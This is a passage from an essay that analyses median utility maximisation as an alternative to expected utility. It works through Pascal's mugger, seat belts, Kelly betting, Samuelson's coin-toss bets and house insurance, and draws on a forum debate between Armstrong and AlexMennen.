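Wilkinson wants to keep expected value theory and extend it. One extension he considers, Relative Expectation Theory, matches the outcomes of two options quantile by quantile, lowest with lowest and median with median, and averages the gaps between them. It gives the right answer in the first three cases but no answer in the fourth. The median rule uses only the middle gap. That gap always exists, so the rule always gives an answer, but because it uses no other gap, the answer can leave out nearly everything that distinguishes the options.

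### Refusing for the wrong reason

AlexMennen wasn't impressed that median maximisers refuse to pay the mugger, since a rule that picked its answers at random would refuse about half the time. AlexMennen argued that median maximisers refuse for a bad reason. Somebody deciding whether to wear a seatbelt on the only car journey they will ever make faces a small, certain nuisance if they buckle it and a tiny chance of death if they don't. Paying the mugger is likewise a small, certain cost, and refusing him brings a tiny chance of something terrible. Median maximisation treats the two problems the same way, so a median maximiser would neither pay nor buckle up. AlexMennen thinks important differences between the two cases make it right to refuse the mugger but wrong to go without the seatbelt. Since the rule ignores those differences, its success with the mugger is no evidence that it will do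 well elsewhere.

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* sharpens a similar difficulty with two cases. A shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. A warlord asks for the same change and promises to release medicine that will save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value and treats both as extremely unlikely to pay off. He would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would agree, though a few of those he asked felt free to decline both. Maximising expected value means accepting both offers or neither, while maximising median utility, with nothing else at stake, means rejecting both.

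Kaczmarek attributes the difference to what would have to be true for each offer to pay off. Snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of how the world works and magic doesn't, so he lets an agent ignore outcomes that occur only on theories the agent scarcely believes. AlexMennen attributes the difference to what people value, and takes our refusal to pay the mugger as evidence that our utilities have an upper bound. The median rule doesn't use information about how credible the theory behind an outcome is or whether utilities are bounded.

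Houshalter questioned whether buckling up is clearly right for someone who will ride in a car only once and face no other risks, since leaving the belt off almost always gives the better result. AlexMennen replied with the 49% button, which has the same structure but a much more obvious answer.

Armstrong's post had already called the rule's verdict on the single journey ridiculous, and he told AlexMennen that examples of odd behaviour in one-off choices were trivial to construct. His claim was about whole policies, where outcomes that lie away from the median in a single choice may affect the overall median. He asked critics either to say that the isolated failures were bad enough to reject the rule, however well it did in practice, or to find real cases where it went wrong. AlexMennen thought both options were available and took the first, arguing that a procedure that gets easy isolated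 problems wrong can't be trusted with complicated ones.

I think AlexMennen is right about the reason for the refusal, and Armstrong's reply doesn't really dispute it.

 

Uncertainty about the rest of life does make the rule treat the seat belt differently from the mugger, as AlexMennen partly conceded later in the exchange. If the belt removes a one-in-a-million risk of death, the translator will put up with a nuisance worth slightly over a cent to wear it, a million times what she would pay the mugger. But that difference comes entirely from the probabilities. If the two risks had the same odds, she would value them equally, and she would pay the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of earning $49,000.

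## When many decisions are combined

Armstrong responded to the seat-belt problem by arguing that nobody makes only one decision. To stay consistent, a median maximiser must choose a policy for its whole lifetime. Over that lifetime it faces thousands of small risks, which together can shift the median even if none of them would alone. According to *Median utility rather than mean?*, the agent's decisions then come close to those of someone who maximises average utility. The mathematics behind this claim is sound, but it depends on conditions that real decisions often fail to meet.

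### How far the median can be from the mean

For any lottery that has a mean, the median lies within one *mean absolute deviation* of it. This is the average distance of the outcomes from the mean, and it is never larger than the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance. If X is the outcome, μ its mean, *m* its median and σ its standard deviation, then

|μ − *m*| = |E(X − *m*)| ≤ E|X − *m*| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ √E(X − μ)² = σ,

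where E stands for the average. The first inequality holds because gaps above and below the median can cancel on the left-hand side and can't on the right. The next holds because no point has a smaller average distance from the outcomes than the median has. If we start below the median and move a little to the right, we get closer to more than half of the probability and further from the rest, so the average distance falls. The same argument works from the other side. The last inequality holds because the average of some squares is never less than the square of the average.

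The five-outcome lottery at the start of this report has a mean of 41 and a median of 20, a difference of 21. The average distance from the median is 30, the average distance from the mean is 36.3, and the standard deviation is 55.6.

The median is a poor approximation of the mean when the mean is 41 and the gap is 21. But if the agent plays 100 independent copies of the lottery and adds up the utilities, the mean of the total is 100 times as large, while the standard deviation is only 10 times as large, because good and bad luck partly offset each other. The mean is now 4,100, and the median can't be below 3,544. With 10,000 copies, the median must be within 1.4% of the mean. The true gap is much smaller than these limits allow, and stays at around 20 however many copies the agent plays, while the total grows.

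Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, had used this shrinking spread six years earlier without mentioning medians. The paper replaces independence with two weaker conditions. If a lottery's standard deviation is a small enough fraction of its mean, the agent must value the lottery at almost its mean. The agent must also not be risk-loving, so it never values a lottery at more than its mean. Suppose the agent will be offered *n* independent lotteries, all with the same positive mean β and standard deviations of at most K. Accepting all of them gives a total with mean *n*β and standard deviation at most K√*n*. For large *n*, that spread is tiny relative to the mean, so the agent values the total at nearly *n*β. If it refused more than a small share of the lotteries, the rest would have a lower mean than that, and it couldn't value them above their mean. It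 therefore has to accept nearly all of them. Armstrong concludes that even without independence, aggregation brings back expected utility.

The median rule meets the condition about narrow lotteries because of the bound, but it violates the condition about risk, since a 51% chance of $6 has a mean of $3.06 and a median of $6. The conclusion still holds, by a slightly different argument. If the agent accepts *k* of the lotteries, the median total is at most *k*β + K√*k*. If it accepts all *n*, the median total is at least *n*β − K√*n*. So a median maximiser refuses at most 2K√*n*/β of them. When the standard deviation is ten times the mean, it can refuse at most 2,000 of 10,000 favourable lotteries, or 20,000 of a million.

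### Repeating one deal

Armstrong gave AlexMennen a simpler case. An agent whose utility is proportional to money can buy tickets at £*q* each, and each ticket independently wins £1 with probability *p*. An expected-utility maximiser buys every ticket if *p* is greater than *q*. A median maximiser who sees only one ticket refuses it whenever *p* is below one half, however cheap it is.

The number of wins among several tickets follows a binomial distribution, whose median differs from its mean by at most the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Suppose a ticket costs £0.20 and pays £1 with probability 0.3. The median maximiser refuses a single ticket. If there are two, it buys both, because it then has a 51% chance of at least one win, and its median profit is £0.60. If there are a hundred, it buys 99, which gives a median of 30 wins, because the hundredth would cost £0.20 without raising the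 median number of wins. Its expected profit is £9.90, against £10 for someone who buys them all. Armstrong claims that the expected loss from following the median rule is always less than £1, no matter how many tickets there are.

That £1 is the size of the prize, so the guarantee means little when the prize is rare and large. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning £2,000, so it pays £2 on average. The median result includes a win only when the chance of no wins in *n* tickets, 0.999ⁿ, falls below one half, which takes 693 tickets. For a small probability *p* the number is about 0.69/*p*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*). A median maximiser who will only ever be offered 692 of these tickets buys none and gives up an expected £692, but one who will be offered 693 buys them all.

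### Seat belts and muggers

Armstrong's seat belt example has the same structure. He supposes that each car journey carries an independent 1/Ω chance of a death that a belt would prevent, for some large number Ω. Buckling up is a trivial nuisance, and no number of repetitions is as bad as dying. If the agent will make ρΩ journeys in its life and ρ is below 0.5, never wearing a belt gives the best median utility. Armstrong got 0.5 by adding up the separate risks, but the chance of surviving every journey without a belt is about e^(−ρ), which stays above one half until ρ reaches about 0.69. If the risk is one in a million, a median maximiser can leave its belt off for about 693,000 journeys.

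His answer is to count all of life's other small dangers, including those that sensible people avoid without thinking, such as provoking colleagues to fights or walking along the edges of tall buildings. Suppose there are three million of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance of death. An agent who took no precautions would have a 95% chance of dying from one of them. The median maximiser takes about 2.3 million precautions, just enough to make survival the median outcome, and skips the rest. It acts like a prudent person more than three quarters of the time, but its chance of dying is still just under 50%, as Armstrong acknowledged.

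He then brings in injuries, which are more common than deaths. Suppose, with invented rates, that each skipped precaution also carries a ten-in-a-million chance of a serious injury and a hundred-in-a-million chance of a light one, and that even a light injury is worse than taking any number of precautions. The agent wants a better than even chance of getting through life unhurt, so it can skip only about 6,200 precautions, which gives it a 0.6% chance of dying as a result. It avoids death only because the same precautions happen to prevent both injuries and deaths. AlexMennen pointed out that an agent already in the lower half of its outcomes has no reason to avoid anything worse.

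If two light injuries are worse than one, and the nuisance of taking precautions can outweigh an injury, the same reasoning applies as with the tickets. The median number of injuries is within 1 of the average number, so the agent takes nearly every precaution that is worth the trouble on average.

Armstrong accepts that enough independent muggings would persuade a median maximiser to pay, and approves of this "for stupidly large values of 'enough'". If each mugging has a one in a trillion chance of paying off, it takes about 693 billion muggings before the median result includes a payoff, or 22,000 years at one mugging a second. At five dollars each, the agent would hand over about $3.5 trillion, so it would agree to pay only if a single payoff were worth more than that.

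These muggings also have to be independent, and it is hard to see how they could be. One in a trillion is the agent's credence that somebody has magic powers from outside the Matrix, and if such powers don't exist, every mugger is lying. When one fact settles all the cases, paying 693 billion muggers is no more likely to bring any benefit than paying one, so a median maximiser refuses them all. An expected-utility maximiser who pays the first mugger still pays every one, because the expected utility of all the payments together is the sum of their individual expected utilities, whether or not the muggings are independent.

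### Shared causes and heavy tails

The outcomes of everyday decisions can also share a cause, as when one drought damages the crops in all fifty of a farmer's fields. If a single draw decides all hundred of the £0.20 tickets, an agent who buys them has a 30% chance of gaining £80 and a 70% chance of losing £20. The median maximiser refuses them, as it would refuse one ticket, although the expected profit is still £10. Because the tickets all win or lose together, losses on some are never offset by wins on others, and the standard deviation of the total profit grows as fast as the mean when more tickets are added.

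In a comment on Armstrong's post, Lumifer raised a different problem, that the variance may be infinite and "Not everything converges to a Gaussian". Armstrong replied that his bound needs only the mean absolute deviation, which is finite whenever the mean is. Weaker measures of spread can also replace the standard deviation. If the average of |X − μ|^*r* is finite for some *r* between 1 and 2, the bound on the gap, relative to the total, shrinks in proportion to *n*^(1/*r* − 1) or faster. But this can be extremely slow. Halving the relative bound takes four times as many decisions when *r* is 2, eight times when *r* is 1.5, and about 2,000 times when *r* is 1.1.

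In the St Petersburg game, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes it, somebody tosses a fair coin until the first tails and pays the player 2ᴺ if it comes on toss N. The first toss contributes ½ × 2 to the expected payoff, the second ¼ × 4, and so on. Every toss adds 1, so the expected payoff is infinite, and someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. The median payoff is 2, because half of all games end on the first toss.

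For repeated plays, a theorem of William Feller's takes the place of the usual law of large numbers. As *n* grows, the total from *n* plays divided by *n* log₂ *n* converges in probability to 1. The median total is therefore of order *n* log₂ *n*, which is somewhat over 10 per play for a thousand plays and somewhat over 20 for a million. The price a median maximiser will pay per play rises without limit as the number of plays grows, but the maximiser would need to expect hundreds of millions of plays before paying 30 for each. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson observed that, whatever price somebody pays per game, their chance of coming out as far ahead as they like approaches certainty if they play for long enough.

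Irgy also objected to Armstrong that real games are finite and so have finite means. Houshalter replied with a game that stops after a fixed number of tosses. If the limit is a hundred, the expected payoff is 100, but nearly all of it comes from runs of luck that nobody will ever see. The median is still 2, and Houshalter thought the median maximiser was right not to pay $100. Irgy would also refuse if the prizes were money, but because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with no other money values the unlimited game at just 4. Unlike the median rule, this calculation accounts for how much each prize is worth to the winner.

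### Which utility function?

Irgy's reply raises a difficulty for the claim that the median rule approximates expected utility. The median rule uses only the ranking of outcomes, but the best policy by expected utility also depends on the scores we give them. It is therefore unclear which utility function the median rule is supposed to approximate.

Armstrong's post takes any utility function that fits the agent's ranking and applies the bound to it. This is legitimate, but the bound becomes relatively small only for a function on which the effects of separate decisions *add up*. Samuelson's paper contains a good test. He offered some lunch colleagues a bet on one toss of a coin, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them, a distinguished scholar, turned it down because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. These are the choices of a median maximiser.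 If we take the lowest median, one bet has a median of −$100. A hundred bets have a median of $5,000, with only about one chance in 2,300 of an overall loss. (The scholar also refused two bets, which a median maximiser would accept.)

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. He proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach, they must also refuse any sequence of such bets. Suppose they have agreed to 100 bets and have played 99. They would refuse the last one if they could, whatever had happened so far, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

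For example, suppose this person has a score for how badly off they are, which doubles whenever they lose $100 and halves whenever they gain $100, and their utility is minus the score. On average, one bet multiplies the score by ½ × (2 + ¼) = 1.125, so they refuse it. A hundred bets multiply it by 1.125¹⁰⁰, which is about 130,000, because rare runs of heavy losses dominate the average. Although the dollars add up, the tosses are independent and no outcome is extreme, each further bet makes the package worse for this person. A median maximiser with the same ranking of outcomes would take all hundred. The bound still applies to this person's utilities, but it is enormous.

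When the payoffs of many decisions are sums of money that add up, the median rule approximates maximising expected money. This is the wrong target for someone whose utility is not proportional to money. AlexMennen had asked Armstrong why, if the rule was defended as an approximation to maximising expected utility, one shouldn't simply maximise expected utility. The objection is stronger if the rule may be approximating this for a utility function the agent doesn't have. Armstrong recognised that an agent might think certain rare events especially bad, and suggested adding hypothetical choices about them to the agent's real ones until they affected the median. But the designer would need to know how many to add, which depends on how bad the events are, and the median rule was supposed to work without that information.

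Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to divide the risk instead of multiplying it, by taking a hundred bets that each risked $1 to win $2. Almost anyone will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough. Insurers benefit in the same way when many owners share the risk of each ship. Merely insuring more ships increases the largest possible loss. A median maximiser accepts a hundred bets at either the original or the smaller stakes.

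Samuelson's theorem depends on the person refusing the single bet at every level of wealth. In his last footnote, he allowed that someone might reasonably refuse one bet but accept a long series if single bets became acceptable to them as they grew richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and argued that accepting long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility and quite usual. But according to Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Ross's conditions require a limit on how much utility the agent can lose and no limit on how much it can gain. Under the standard assumption that people mind a bet of a given size less as they become richer, Whelan finds that extra bets make the offer harder to accept. With a utility of −1/wealth, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to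 accept eleven.

### Stakes that compound

Gains and losses often multiply instead of adding, because what people can stake tomorrow depends on what they have left today. Logarithms turn these products into sums. If an agent makes many independent bets and always stakes the same fraction of its wealth, the median of its log wealth will therefore be relatively close to the mean. Taking logarithms preserves order, so the fraction that maximises median log wealth also maximises median wealth. Maximising median wealth is then approximately the same as maximising the *expected logarithm* of wealth.

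Gamblers know the policy of maximising the expected logarithm as the *Kelly criterion*, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. For bets that win or lose the amount staked, the Kelly stake is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of current wealth, where *p* is the probability of winning. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) uses the example of a coin that wins 60% of the time, for which the stake is 20% of current wealth.

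Suppose someone makes 100 such bets and stakes the same fraction *f* of their wealth each time. The median number of wins is 60, so median wealth is (1 + *f*)⁶⁰ × (1 − *f*)⁴⁰ times the starting amount. This is highest when 60/(1 + *f*) = 40/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. Mean wealth is (1 + 0.2*f*)¹⁰⁰ times the starting amount, which increases with *f*, so it is highest when the bettor stakes everything.

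| Stake | Median final wealth (start = 1) | Mean final wealth | Chance of ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 6% |
| 20% | 7.5 | 50 | 18% |
| 40% | 0.78 | 2,200 | 54% |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million | almost 100% |

Someone who stakes everything on every bet is left with nothing unless all 100 bets win. The probability of winning them all is less than one in 10²², and doing so would multiply their wealth by 2¹⁰⁰.

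Even at the Kelly stake, the gap between mean and median wealth grows with every bet. After 1,000 bets, the median is about 560 million times the starting wealth and the mean is about 10¹⁷ times. *Optimal Betting* (2025) uses the central limit theorem to calculate how widely log wealth spreads around its mean. For 100 bets at the Kelly stake, the same calculation puts about two thirds of outcomes between 1 and 55 times the starting wealth.

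Ethier (2004) reports in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* that the connection with the median was less well known than the Kelly system's other properties. Ethier had noted the connection in 1988 under assumptions about very long runs, later proved it more generally, and argued that it is a point in the system's favour. Over a few bets, Kelly stakes are a poor match for those that maximise the median. A median maximiser with one bet to make stakes everything, because the bet will probably win. If it has two bets and must stake the same fraction on each, it stakes nothing, because the median result is one win and one loss.

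The discrepancy is larger if the agent can vary its stakes from bet to bet, as Armstrong's policy-choosing agent could. Suppose it plans to finish with 35 times its starting wealth if at least 60 of the 100 bets win, and with nothing otherwise. Since the bets pay even money, the wealth it needs at any moment is halfway between what it would need after a win and what it would need after a loss, and it stakes half the difference. Working back from the end, we find that the plan requires 35 times its starting wealth, multiplied by the probability that a *fair* coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100. That probability is 2.8%, so the agent can just afford the plan and never has to borrow. Its bets win more often than a fair coin lands heads, so the plan succeeds 54% of the time.

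The plan has a median of 35 and a 46% chance of ruin, while Kelly betting has a median of 7.5. The plan finishes ahead of Kelly betting only about 30% of the time, so it is another option that has a higher median but usually loses to the alternative. Kelly betting maximises the median among policies that stake a constant fraction of wealth. An agent who maximised the median over all policies would instead choose something like this plan, which is far more reckless than anything a person with logarithmic utility would accept.

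Professional bettors often stake only a fixed proportion of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) finds that, in a continuous-time market, this strategy is also inconsistent for an investor who maximises the median, unless the proportion is 100%.

The economist Ole Peters reaches the same pair of utility functions without using medians. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he replaces the average over possible outcomes with the rate at which one person's wealth grows over time. Maximising this rate is equivalent to maximising expected log wealth when wealth multiplies, and expected wealth when gains add. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's attitudes to risk shifted between the two in the predicted direction.

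### Samuelson and the long run

Breiman showed in 1961 that, in the long run, maximising expected log wealth is the best strategy by two natural standards, the expected time it takes to reach a distant target and the size of the fortune after a given number of plays. Several authors inferred that anyone with a long enough horizon should follow it. Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, rejected the inference. He later granted, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), that the Kelly bettor would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays. But he was acting on his own tastes for risk, and a high chance of finishing behind someone else didn't show that those tastes were wrong. A person whose utility is proportional to money should stake everything each time. The Kelly bettor will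 almost certainly finish ahead, and more bets only make this more certain, but staking everything still has the higher expected utility.

*Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* explains why the law of large numbers doesn't make the median outcome match the average. A player starts with $100 and bets half of their money on each of 100 fair coin tosses. A winning stake comes back threefold, so each win doubles their money and each loss halves it. Exactly 50 wins leave them with $100, while 51 wins leave $400 and 49 leave $25, and these last two results average $212.50. The proportion of wins settles near one half, but the number of wins still varies, and each extra win multiplies the result by four. A policy designed for the typical case can therefore do badly on average.

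The theorists who defend Kelly betting mostly concede this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees with Samuelson's theoretical points and recommends the method for its practical record. He illustrates the danger with 1,000 simulated runs, each starting with $1,000 and making 700 bets with a 14% advantage. Kelly betting gave a median final wealth of $17,269 and a mean of $48,135, but 13% of the runs failed to make a profit and the worst finished with $18. Staking half as much gave a median of $8,043, and under 5% of those runs failed to make a profit.

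Ziemba also quotes a reply by the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability one, the Kelly investor is eventually ahead of a rival with a lower expected log return and stays ahead forever. Markowitz thought it fair to call this doing better in the long run, but granted that it doesn't settle what an investor with a finite life should do. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, also defended the method but warned that real investors never reach the limit, so they need to know how quickly the chance of falling behind declines.

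None of this makes a case for the median. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* reports one argument for Kelly that doesn't assume logarithmic utility, which is that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time because none has a higher median. The conclusion doesn't follow, since an option with a lower median can win most comparisons, and it is false for a single bet. On the 60% coin, a stake of 30% beats the Kelly stake of 20% whenever the bet wins, which is 60% of the time. The post also argues that if Kelly's advice seems sensible, this is probably because our utility is roughly logarithmic in money. That is a better explanation than a preference for medians, because a strict median maximiser would abandon Kelly's advice and accept a 46% chance of ruin.

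The case for maximising expected utility doesn't depend on repeated decisions. In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. He imagines a thousand people drowning. The safe option rescues one of them at random, giving each a 0.1% chance of living, while the risky option gives each a 1% chance. All thousand want the rescuer to take the risk, even though it will probably save nobody, and their reasons don't depend on the choice being repeated. A median maximiser that expects only this emergency saves the one. If it expects 69 such emergencies with independent odds, it takes the risk in all of them, because at least one success is then more likely than not. Its choice for each group therefore depends on emergencies that don't involve that group, even though each option gives the people in the water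 the same chances as before.

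## Serious risks that the rule still neglects

Counting an agent's other decisions, as Armstrong recommends, can make a median maximiser careful about small risks. AlexMennen's objections in the comments under *Median utility rather than mean?* are mostly about large risks, and several still hold however many other decisions the agent makes.

### The button

AlexMennen describes a button that has a 49% chance of killing whoever presses it and otherwise pays them $5. The median maximiser presses it. AlexMennen stipulates that this is the only decision the agent will ever make, so nobody can defend the choice by appealing to its other decisions.

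Houshalter didn't defend pressing. He answered that he had never called the median rule optimal, and elsewhere in the discussion he wrote that "Median utility by itself doesn't work". He claimed that an agent who chooses whole policies can follow the median, the mean or any number of other rules without contradicting itself, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. AlexMennen replied that we care about the outcome, not the policy. In some cases we can already tell which action is right, and a policy that reliably gets those cases right has to do so for reasons similar to ours, which excludes most policies.

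AlexMennen has the stronger argument here. When there is only one decision, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, and pressing the button can be consistent and still be a terrible mistake.

Uncertainty about the rest of life is a better defence. The freelance translator, whose income has a standard deviation of $10,000, loses about $20,600 of median income if she takes on a 49% chance of death, so she turns down the $5. But she would press the button for $21,000, because that would raise her median income by about $400.

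Offering more buttons doesn't solve the problem either. An agent with no other uncertainty that is offered a hundred of them presses exactly one, because a second press would cut its chance of survival to 26%. It is right to refuse the other 99, but the one press still gives it a 49% chance of dying.

### Death and a light injury ranked equal

AlexMennen also compared a policy that has a 49% chance of death and no chance of injury with one that has a 49% chance of a light injury and no chance of anything worse. If the two policies lead to the same results the other 51% of the time, they have the same median utility, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them.

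A tie-break that tells the agent to take the less harmful of two policies when their medians are equal fails if the less harmful policy costs even slightly more. Suppose the policy with the light injury costs a penny more. The penny comes off the outcomes in the better half as well, so the median falls by a penny, the tie-break no longer applies, and the agent chooses the 49% chance of death.

The same indifference affects what the agent plans to do after an accident. If an injury is bad enough to put it in the worse half of its outcomes, nothing it does next can lower the median of the policy it started with. It therefore has no reason, when it draws up the policy, to include any effort to prevent further damage. (An agent that forgot its policy and chose afresh in the hospital would have a new set of prospects with a new median, and would want to get better. Armstrong's agent is supposed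 to choose once.)

Armstrong replied, as he had about the seat belt, that decisions accumulate, and that an agent who wants to avoid light injuries will take nearly all the precautions that prevent deaths. AlexMennen answered that this depends on how much the agent must give up to avoid injuries compared with avoiding death.

For example, a worker may face a 40% chance of a light injury, an independent 40% chance of death, and no other uncertainty. The worker would rather pay any sum they have than suffer either. One safety device removes the risk of injury for £10, and another removes the risk of death for £11. Without a device, the worker has a 36% chance of escaping unhurt. Either device alone raises that chance to 60%, which makes the median outcome an unhurt one. A median maximiser therefore buys the cheaper device and keeps a 40% chance of death.

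So Armstrong's reply works when the same precaution guards against both the common harm and the grave one, as a seat belt does. When the precautions are separate, the agent chooses whichever will raise its chance of avoiding harm above one half with the least sacrifice, regardless of how bad each harm is.

### House insurance

Armstrong maintained that the median rule does much better in real life than its failures in simple theoretical problems suggest. AlexMennen replied with the example of house insurance, a real decision that a median maximiser would get wrong. Losing a house is a bad outcome even with the insurance money, so a fire puts the owner in the worse half of their outcomes either way. The money makes that outcome less bad without changing the median, so a median maximiser gives it no value.

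Armstrong didn't see how insurance differed from the seat belt. He proposed treating it the same way, by considering all the financial decisions in a person's life and, if those weren't enough, all their decisions. AlexMennen explained that a seat belt, as they had been modelling it, makes the difference between being dead and being fine, and so moves the agent from one half of the outcomes to the other, while insurance makes the difference between bad and worse.

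As an invented example, suppose a homeowner's lifetime wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £100,000. The homeowner also faces an independent 10% lifetime chance of a fire that costs £300,000. Full insurance costs £30,000 at the *fair* price, which is the average amount the insurer will pay out. We can also assume, in the median rule's favour, that the payout makes good everything the fire destroys.

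Measure wealth *x* from its median without any fire, in units of £100,000, and let Φ(*x*) be the chance that a standard normal variable is *x* or less. The uninsured homeowner's median solves

0.9Φ(*x*) + 0.1Φ(*x* + 3) = 0.5,

which gives *x* ≈ −0.139. The risk of fire lowers median wealth by about £13,900. That isn't nothing, so AlexMennen's original figure was too low for somebody with this much uncertainty about everything else. It is still less than half the fair price, and a median maximiser refuses the insurance. If the fire cost £3 million instead, the fair price would be £300,000 and the homeowner would pay about £14,000.

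By comparison, a person who maximises expected utility, and who values an extra pound half as much each time they become £200,000 richer, would pay up to about £48,500 for full insurance. This limit stays the same however uncertain the rest of their wealth is, as long as that uncertainty is independent of the fire. They would buy at the fair price, and would still buy if the insurer added 50% for its costs and profit.

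The two rules also differ on which part of the cover matters. Suppose the insurer sells the cover in three slices of £100,000, each with a fair price of £10,000, and the buyer adds them one at a time.

| Slice of cover | Loss that remains after a fire | Most a median maximiser would pay for the slice | Most the expected-utility maximiser would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £200,000 | £800 | £21,000 |
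| Second | £100,000 | £4,200 | £15,800 |
| Third | £0 | £8,900 | £11,700 |

An expected-utility maximiser values the first slice most because it makes a very bad outcome less bad. That slice is nearly worthless to a median maximiser, because someone who has just lost £200,000 is almost as certain to end up in the worse half of outcomes as someone who has just lost £300,000. Only the last slice lifts many outcomes back above the median.

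Rostek (2010) found the same pattern in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, a peer-reviewed paper on the rule. The paper models prescription drug insurance for older Americans. Each person's drug costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, and competing insurers offer every contract at its fair price. A contract pays a chosen share of the costs up to a chosen limit. Expected-utility maximisers with diminishing marginal utility all take full cover. Quantile maximisers do so only if they consider nothing but their worst outcome, and the others insure what Rostek calls a typical state.

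Suppose medical costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. A person with no insurance has a median cost of $5,000, and a person with full insurance pays a premium of $5,000. A contract that covers the first $5,000 of costs and nothing beyond has a fair premium of $3,750. Half the time the buyer pays only the premium, so their median cost is $3,750, the lowest that any of these contracts can offer. A median maximiser would therefore choose this contract, which covers ordinary prescriptions but could leave the buyer paying as much as $8,750, including the premium, for a serious illness.

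Rostek doesn't present this as a refutation. Someone who assumes they have median health and so expects median costs needs far less information than expected utility requires, and Rostek suggests that the model could help explain why people choose different amounts of cover. The model is harder to defend as advice. Rostek warns against using quantile maximisation where the spread of outcomes is a concern, and insurance is surely such a case.

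An electrical engineer made a similar distinction in the discussion of Armstrong's post. When designing a circuit, the engineer first assumes that every part behaves exactly as rated, so a 220-ohm resistor has a resistance of 220 ohms. This shows what the circuit will probably do. If failure would matter, the engineer then checks the circuit with every part at the edge of its tolerance, in the worst combination. On this view, the median is a substitute for average utility that is easier to calculate and is suitable when little depends on the other cases.

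### When further decisions help

The homeowner's valuation depends on the spread in the rest of their wealth, and the effect is large.

| Standard deviation of other wealth | Most a median maximiser would pay for full insurance |
|---|---|
| £0 | £0 |
| £30,000 | £4,200 |
| £100,000 | £13,900 |
| £300,000 | £26,700 |
| £1,000,000 | £29,700 |

A loss affects the median only by moving outcomes from above it to below it. When the spread of outcomes is small compared with the loss, a fire moves nearly all the outcomes that were above the median to below it, so a larger loss would have almost the same effect. When the spread is much larger than the loss, a fire moves only the outcomes that were slightly above the median. Doubling the loss then moves about twice as many, so the effect on the median is roughly proportional to the size of the loss.

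This is why Armstrong's advice to consider all of one's financial decisions together is partly right. If their results add to the same total as the fire, and if they make that total uncertain enough, the homeowner values the insurance almost as they would by maximising average money. But the second condition is demanding, and a lot of small decisions, such as those about broadband contracts, won't meet it. Raising the standard deviation from £100,000 to £300,000 takes nine times the variance. Because the variances of independent risks add, the homeowner would need eight further sets of risks, each as large as everything in their financial life apart from the fire.

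Armstrong's advice works much better for a loss that comes in small pieces. If the homeowner faces a hundred independent risks, each with a 10% chance of costing £3,000, the expected loss is still £30,000. The median also falls by almost exactly £30,000, so the homeowner will pay nearly the fair price to be rid of them all. But most people hardly need insurance against many modest losses. They do need it against a single ruinous loss, which the rule handles worst.

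The figure in the table also never reaches £30,000, however far the spread increases. To cover their costs, insurers must on average charge more than they pay out. A median maximiser in this position therefore never buys fire insurance from a solvent insurer. At best, it values the cover as much as someone who cares only about average wealth, and that person wouldn't buy it either.

The repair does not work for some decisions. AlexMennen complained that Armstrong's defence assumes away choices that "selectively have significant consequences only in very good or very bad outcomes". Suppose somebody offers the homeowner a guarantee that pays £100,000 if their lifetime wealth, including the effects of fires and all other decisions, falls in the worst tenth of its range. If that wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £100,000, the worst tenth begins about £128,000 below the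 median, so the payment still leaves every one of those outcomes at least £28,000 below the median. The guarantee has a fair price of £10,000, but it is worth nothing to a median maximiser because it leaves the median unchanged. Adding more decisions can't change this unless they also change the guarantee, because the total that triggers it already includes their effects. Public safety nets resemble this guarantee in that they pay out when a person's affairs as a whole have gone badly.

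AlexMennen objected more generally that Armstrong was treating a life's utility as a sum of the effects of separate decisions, whereas real decisions interact in more complicated ways. Armstrong denied that he needed sums, but said he didn't know whether interactions would make matters better or worse. He later granted that it wasn't clear what the rule converges on in the real world, but maintained that AlexMennen's examples weren't enough to show that it was bad. His defence is hard to accept for the insurance example, because it is an ordinary decision of ordinary size, and the rule handles it well only with sums far larger than most people's finances.

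### Gains above the median

Each of these failures also has a counterpart involving good outcomes. Rostek's Pivotal Monotonicity axiom makes this symmetry explicit. It requires each option to have a *pivotal* event, whose outcome determines how good the option is. The agent's preferences stay the same if we replace any outcome better than the pivotal one with another that is at least as good as the pivotal one, or any worse outcome with another that is no better than the pivotal one. For example, replacing a fortune with a small improvement on the pivotal outcome, or the reverse, makes no difference to the agent's preferences.

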